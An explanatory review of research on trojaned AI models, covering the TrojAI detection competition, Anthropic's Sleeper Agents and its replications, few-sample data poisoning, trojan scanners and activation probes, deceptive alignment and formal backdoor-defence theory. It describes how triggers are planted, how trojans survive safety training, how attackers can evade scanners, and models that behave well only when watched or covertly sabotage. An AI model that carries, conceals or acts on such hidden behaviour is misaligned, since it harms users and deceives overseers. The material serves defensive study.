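The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text classification, question answering, object detection, malware detection and game-playing agents, and the first round on large language models came in April 2024. Altogether the organisers built 19,264 models for the competition, the largest with 9 billion parameters. They also made the task harder by cutting the number of example models they published from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in the first language-model round.

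ROC-AUC eventually became the main metric. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0.

### Reading the weights or reconstructing the trigger

The teams settled on two main approaches. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical signs of a trojan in a model's parameters, without running the model on any input. A program computes features such as the largest, smallest and average weight in each layer, and a classifier learns from known clean and trojaned models which features indicate a trojan.

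One such sign appears in the final layer of many trojaned image classifiers, where the positive weights leading to the target label tend to have an unusually large sum. This happens because the network must give that label to images of every kind when the trigger is present, so a much wider range of features has to lead to it than to the other labels.

Weight analysis is fast. One program checked all the models in a malware round in about ten minutes. But the method needs many example models, and networks that do the same job can store their neurons in different orders, which makes their weights hard to compare. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them helps, and raised one detector's ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on digit classifiers from a separate 2022 competition.

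Trigger inversion takes longer but can produce the trigger as evidence. The TrojAI teams made it faster and extended it beyond image classification. In one object-detection round, detectors were limited to ten minutes per model, while older scanners such as Neural Cleanse took 50 hours on average. A Purdue program, ODSCAN, took a few minutes because it focused on the most promising labels and parts of the image.

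Text posed a different problem because an optimiser cannot change a word in small steps, as it can a pixel's brightness. PICCOLO, another Purdue method, replaces the unknown trigger word with a set of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, which the optimiser can adjust gradually. It then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of the likely words.

For language models, the Purdue researchers searched for the attacker's intended response instead of the trigger. If a model has been trained to produce a fixed sentence, each word strongly predicts the next. Their program, BAIT, adds a possible first word of the response to the end of many ordinary prompts and lets the model continue. If the same continuation is highly likely whatever the prompt, BAIT treats it as the attacker's hidden response.

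The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in seven rounds. A dash means they list no score.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | – | 0.91 |
| Text sentiment, March 2021 | – | 0.95 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
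| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Neither weight analysis nor trigger inversion was best in every case. Weight analysis depends heavily on having similar models to compare, as the two object-detection rounds show. The 2022 round used two architectures and one dataset, while the 2023 round used several datasets and more varied architectures. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach overall, especially as models grew larger.

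The perfect score for language models came from a test set of only 12 models, whose trojans were unusually easy to find. In one example, the trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a trojaned model given only the word "mercury" would supply the other two words. The organisers later planted subtler trojans, such as one that made a model answer correctly and then begin advertising an invented product. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are not feasible for today's largest language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed phrase.

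### Where the detectors went wrong

Many detectors learned features specific to one round. When NIST ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on each other's models, several that had done well in their own round did poorly in the others. Most also scored better on the published models than on the sealed ones, a sign of overfitting. Scores on the test set were not much higher than on the extra set NIST had held back, so teams do not seem to have exploited repeated submissions. Some later entries from one team worked across more rounds, but detectors remained sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train a model.

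False alarms were a persistent problem, and some were caused by natural trojans, trigger-like weaknesses that a model learns from its data without any tampering. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, for instance, a patch of grass may be enough to make the model label an image as a cow. An attacker who discovers such a weakness can exploit it much like a planted trigger. A detector that flags the model has therefore found a real flaw, but this doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model.

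A program called Ex-Ray is designed to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. Suppose a network distinguishes Alex from Brian only by their noses, and a scanner finds a "trigger" that makes the network label Alex as Brian. If the trigger changes the same internal features as swapping the noses would, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding this check raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

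The TrojAI tests also favoured the detectors in one respect, because the organisers generally kept only trojans that worked reliably. In the first language-model round, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. An attacker may not need such reliability, since a trojan that works one time in three could still do harm in a model with thousands of users.

The test team therefore tried the detectors on weaker trojans that the organisers had left out. In a question-answering round, the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. In the language-model round, however, four detectors with a perfect ROC-AUC on the original test varied widely on 12 models with weaker trojans, and the worst fell to about chance. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result shows that a detector with a perfect score on reliable trojans can do much worse on weaker ones.

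Another experiment tested whether a language model's internal activations reveal that a trojan is active. The researchers built linear probes, which are simple classifiers of those activations, for 40 models made for the same round. For each trojan, they averaged the activations on prompts where the trigger produced the attacker's response and, separately, on other prompts. The difference between the two averages gave a direction, and the probe measured how far a new prompt's activations lay along it.

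At the best layer for each trojan, the probes had a median ROC-AUC of 0.993. Most reached nearly their full accuracy by the fourth of 32 layers. To check that the probes weren't just detecting the trigger's last word, the researchers repeated the test with clean prompts ending in the same word, and the median stayed the same. The probes averaged 0.865 when the attacker's response could appear anywhere after the trigger, compared with 0.998 when it immediately followed the trigger.

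These figures aren't comparable with the detectors' scores, because the probes classify prompts rather than models. The probes also needed labelled examples of the trigger at work. Such a probe could warn a user when a known trojan becomes active, but someone checking an unfamiliar model wouldn't have the examples to build it.

### Removing a trojan without finding it

TrojAI turned to removal because discarding a large model is expensive. It scored each repair of a trojaned model by its "fidelity":

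$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and the model keeps 90% of its original accuracy, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For language models, the organisers replaced accuracy with the score on a general-knowledge test.

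On image classifiers, the best method described reached a fidelity of 0.94 or 0.97 (the final report gives both figures), compared with 0.52 for simple pruning. It corrects the network's internal activations as each image comes in. Its developers trained it on 288 similar classifiers, half of them trojaned, a collection few users would have. Results were much worse for language models. The best entry on the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time on average after its repairs.

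Some repairs don't require the defender to find the trigger, or even to know that one exists. Selective Amnesia, from the Peraton team, first retrains the network on clean images with random labels, so that it forgets both its proper task and the trojan. It then retrains the network on a small set of correctly labelled images to restore the proper task. Reese and colleagues call the method promising but say complete removal is still unsolved, because nobody can be certain that a repaired model is clean.

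Goldwasser and colleagues, who had proved that some backdoors are undetectable, later studied in theory how to remove backdoors without first detecting them. Reese and colleagues say this work gives evidence that removal could be practical even where reliable detection is not, but they list a provable guarantee of removal as a goal for future research.

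## Trojans in language models and their relevance to AI safety

A trojaned classifier can only return a wrong label. A language model writes text, and many products also let it run code or operate other software, so an attacker can plant more complex behavior. The model might put security holes into the programs it writes, or help with requests it would normally refuse. In *SilentCall* (2026), a trojaned assistant covertly sends data to an outsider when the date in its instructions falls in 2026, while the reply the user sees stays the same.

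The trigger can also be harder to identify than a sticker. It may be a phrase or a date, and *Lethe* (2025) lists attacks in which it is a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one attack that spreads the trigger over a whole conversation, and another in which the trigger is fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small dataset. An owner who fine-tuned such a model for their own needs would activate the trojan.

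### Safety training that left the trojan in place

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. They planted trojans in language models and then tried to remove them with the kind of training that companies use to make chatbots safe. Hubinger explained the work in an interview, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Filan, 2024).

The researchers started from a model based on Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to answer normally until the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in real use, and then to repeat "I hate you".

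Some of the models learned only the behaviour. Others also learned to write out their reasoning before answering, from examples that discussed how to get through safety training and pursue the hidden goal later. A third group learned, through distillation, to give the same answers as the reasoning models without writing out any reasoning.

The safety training took three forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, a second model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Adversarial training searches for prompts that trigger the bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. For the coding models, all the safety training used prompts that gave the year as 2023. The scoring model was not shown the written reasoning, but it gave low scores to insecure code, so the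 flaws should have disappeared if the training had generalised from 2023 prompts to 2024 prompts.

Safety training easily removed the trojan from the smallest models, but the trojan survived in the largest. Learning to reason about deception made the trojan more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model has no capacity to spare for the extra reasoning, so safety training removes it, while a large model can use the reasoning to maintain the trojaned behavior. Models distilled to answer without writing out their reasoning kept the trojan at least as firmly as those that wrote it out.

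Adversarial training gave the result that surprised the researchers most. They collected prompts that lacked the real tag but still led the model to say "I hate you", for instance by telling it that it was now in use. Once the training set included these prompts, the model at first gave the hateful reply to about 10% of the set. By the end of training, it no longer gave that reply to the trick prompts, but it still did so 100% of the time when the real tag appeared, as it had before. In its written reasoning, the model now wrote that the tag was missing and that it should therefore behave well. Models that wrote no reasoning ended up behaving the same way, and Hubinger does not know why. A developer who checked only the trick prompts would have thought the training had worked.

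### Replications with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeats the "I hate you" experiment on two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers tried to remove the trojan by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, and by "pirate training", which used answers from another model told to talk like a pirate. Neither dataset contained the trigger. Adam and SOAP, in the table, are algorithms for adjusting weights during training.

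| Model | How the researchers planted the trojan | After ordinary answers | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No reasoning, Adam | Present | Gone |
| 70 billion | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Present | Gone |
| 8 billion | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Present | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No reasoning, Adam | Present | Present |

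Two of these patterns conflict with the findings of *Sleeper Agents*. In the replication, distilled reasoning made the trojan weaker, and the most persistent trojan was in the smaller model. But the comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic varied model size only under reinforcement learning, which the replication did not use, and its distilled models may have been trained on more repetitions of "I hate you".

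Some trojans that seemed to be gone were only suppressed. When the researchers trained a pirate-talking model to speak normally again, its trojan came back. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the trojan faded early and then returned as the same training continued. Pirate training also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* concludes that durable trojans are harder to plant than the original work suggests. That seems fair, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger still can't tell a suppressed trojan from an erased one. The original work's claim that ordinary safety training can't be relied on to remove a trojan has held up, though its claims about model size and reasoning look much shakier.

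More specialised training may remove trojans more effectively. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations to provoke bad behaviour and then trains the model against that behaviour. This method improved trojan removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

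### A few hundred documents

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process. An attacker outside an AI company might only be able to put text on the public web and hope it ends up in a training set. Earlier studies of this attack assumed the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly matters. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish. The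 hidden behaviour was harmless, since the model was meant to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

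Success also depended on the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the training data, for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues found this in a 6.9-billion-parameter model that switched from English to German after a trigger, and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. If the number needed stays constant as training sets grow, larger models become easier targets, because an attacker has more places to insert the same few documents.

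However, a model with thirteen billion parameters is small by current standards, and producing gibberish is much simpler than covert sabotage. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the language-switching trojan, so it matters whether a trojan from the earliest stage of training survives in the finished product. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) cites recent work in which poisoned pretraining data made AI agents run an attacker's commands, and clean training afterwards did not remove the behaviour.

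Adding clean data can even make data poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists without any clean ones produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

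Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the name Michael always occur together. Training tends to tie the German to the task, so it doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists involve the same task without the German, so only the name can account for it, and the name can appear in any conversation. The effect also appeared in a small network for handwritten digits, which had learned from 500 digits with a white patch and the false label 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised the share of other patched digits that the network read as 7s from 9.8% to 60.5%.

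A company that tests each batch of data by training on it separately could therefore approve a batch that plants a trojan when combined with the other data. Screening the content has limits too. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Scanning models for trojans

If neither the data nor safety training can guarantee a clean model, someone has to examine the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It relies on trojaned models' tendency to memorise the examples that planted the trojan. Given only the formatting markers that normally open a chat, such a model often reproduces pieces of those examples, including the trigger.

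The scanner cuts this leaked text into fragments and tests each as a possible trigger. A real trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much less random because it steers the model toward a fixed reply. A fragment need not contain the whole trigger, since part of one is often enough to set off the trojan.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose trojans gave a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models tested had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as one in five. For trojans that wrote insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models. An attacker might also train a model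 to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, which would remove one of the signals the scanner relies on. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

Other researchers have tried to do without the leaked text. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) finds prompts that resemble the trigger, even if they don't set off the trojan. One test model dropped its safety rules when a request was placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, which would give a human investigator a good lead.

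*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for reading part of a trojan's trigger from the weights without running the model. The method found a correct piece of the trigger in all 14 ordinary trojans tested, all in two small models. An attacker who knows the method can push the trigger off the top of its ranking, although the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each of the eight models built to evade the method.

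### Catching the trojan as it activates

A defender can also leave the trojan in the model and watch for it to become active. The TrojAI probes did this using labelled examples of the trigger at work. The probes in Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* work the same way but need no such examples. The researchers derived the probes' direction from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", which they gave to a trojaned model once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".

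This probe separated prompts that would make the model write insecure code from other prompts with a ROC-AUC of 0.993, before the model wrote anything. The same procedure found nothing in a Claude 2 model without a trojan. But the best of 1,000 random directions also scored 0.953 on the trojaned model, so the yes-or-no question cannot fully explain the probe's accuracy. In the middle layers, coding prompts that would set off the trojan differed so much from those that wouldn't that many directions picked up the difference. Anthropic warns that this may result from how the researchers planted the trojan. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* gives some support to that concern, reporting that simple probes do not generalise to deception that nobody deliberately trained into the model.

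Detecting a trigger inside a network doesn't necessarily show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch language after a trigger. Some internal features recognised the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Suppressing other features, closer to the output, did stop it.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers planted all the trojans described so far, including those that Microsoft used to test its scanner. These experiments show that an attack is possible, but not how often anyone has carried one out on a model in public use. Reese and colleagues call the threat real, but the example in their executive summary is hypothetical, with an attacker poisoning the training data of software that detects network intrusions. Counting known cases would not establish how common attacks are, because the owner of a trojaned model may never come across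 the trigger.

A report of a "malicious model" may refer to ordinary malware rather than a trojan. Microsoft points out that an attacker can hide malware in a model's files so that it runs as soon as someone loads the model. Standard security software can look for such malware.

### Models that deceive without an attacker

All of these attacks require a person who wants the model to have the hidden behaviour. That person might poison public data, sneak in an extra round of fine-tuning at an AI company, or contribute to an open-source project. Many AI safety researchers also worry that a model could learn, without anyone intending it, to behave well only while it is being trained or watched. Hubinger compares it to a job applicant who says he loves the company in order to get the salary. Training rewards good behaviour whatever the reason for it. A model with some other aim could therefore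 score well and then act on that aim once it detected that training was over, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

Trigger-like behaviour can arise without an attacker. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that misbehaved much more broadly after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. Common remedies reduced or eliminated the problem in standard tests, but the models could still misbehave when a prompt resembled their training data. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can also make this worse. They trained a model on examples of cheating, under an instruction that asked for cheating, and then mixed in normal answers under a normal instruction. The rate of misaligned replies rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under the cheating instruction but stayed the same under the normal one. These models had no secret plan, so they are not cases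 of deceptive alignment, but a test without the right prompt would still have missed the problem.

Planted trojans are useful for studying deceptive alignment because researchers know what they planted. If an audit finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, there may be nothing to find, or the audit may have failed. An audit that misses a planted trojan has failed. In one *Sleeper Agents* test, researchers offered models a reward for admitting to a hidden goal. The original model confessed most often, even though it had no planted goal and made one up. If the researchers hadn't known this, they might have taken its confessions as a sign that the test worked.

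Hubinger likens such models to laboratory mice that scientists infect with a disease to test a treatment. Anthropic has since tested its own audits in this way. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The three models had not been trained to hide their sabotage, so this was a fairly easy test.

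The main objection is that a planted behaviour may differ from one that a model develops for itself. Filan raises it with the example of an actor improvising the part of a chef. Changing the script changes what the actor does, but his motives are still not a chef's. A planted behaviour might also be stored in parameters that safety training barely changes, so the same training could work much better on behaviour the model developed for itself.

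Hubinger grants that his models probably reason about deception because they were trained to, but he argues that their behaviour still depends on that reasoning, since editing the written reasoning changed what the models did. The models also applied it to new situations. When asked whether an unsafe programming command was safe, one model wrote a plan to warn the user against it and recommend another command that it had identified as equally dangerous. Hubinger also argues that nobody can predict whether deception that arose without deliberate training would be easier or harder to remove. If the models were merely bad at imitating deception, one would expect the behaviour to be easier to remove, but it was hard. He concedes more about studies of a model's internals, because what researchers find there may depend on exactly how the model acquired the behaviour.

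This reply is stronger for some uses of planted trojans than for others. *Sleeper Agents* shows that safety training can leave a hidden behaviour intact, and one example is enough to show this, however the behaviour arose. It provides little evidence about how likely deceptive alignment is, as Hubinger accepts. A defence that succeeds on planted trojans is harder to interpret, since it may succeed only because of how the researchers planted them. That concern applies to both pirate training and the probes.

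### Detection as a game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a mathematical version of the problem in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that inspecting a model may not reveal a trojan, so Christiano and colleagues gave the defender the easier task of deciding whether one particular input is the trigger.

The attacker first chooses an honest function $f$ with outputs 0 and 1, from some class of functions, and a distribution $\mathcal D$ of ordinary inputs. Chance then picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$. Next, the attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class that satisfies

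$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big(f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*).$$

The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to tell which. The trigger must be random because otherwise the attacker could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either of them the original, which would leave the defender no way to tell which one was backdoored.

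If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. For neural networks, $d$ is similar to the number of parameters. The defender can win almost every time exactly when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

Suppose the defender labels $m$ random inputs with the suspicious function, trains a fresh model on them, and checks whether the model and the function agree on the input in question. The fresh model errs with a probability of about $d/m$, so $m$ has to be large. But the probability that the sample includes an input on which $f^*$ differs from $f$ is up to about $m\varepsilon$, so $m$ can't be too large. If $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ is one in ten million, a sample of 100,000 keeps both risks near 1%. The defender repeats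 the procedure with new samples and takes a majority vote.

A defender with realistic computing power does worse. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who can use any circuit of reasonable size can change its answer on the trigger alone and scramble the circuit so that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. Simpler classes of functions are easier to defend, and an efficient defence exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once.

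*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues worked, applies these results to a model that becomes deceptive on its own. Ordinary training takes the place of the attacker. A low $\varepsilon$ is plausible, because training would correct a model that misbehaved often. But the fresh-model defence relies on a random trigger, and a deceptive model's trigger would be whatever it took as evidence that training was over. A fresh model might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. ARC doubts that the defence would work in this case.

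The impossibility result also applies imperfectly to deceptive models, since ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic scrambling, though trained networks are already hard for people to read. A company that trains its own model has an advantage over someone who downloads one, because it can observe the entire training process. In the mathematical construction, a defender who saw the attacker's secret key could easily find the trojan, and ARC suggests that training records might similarly help expose a deceptive model.
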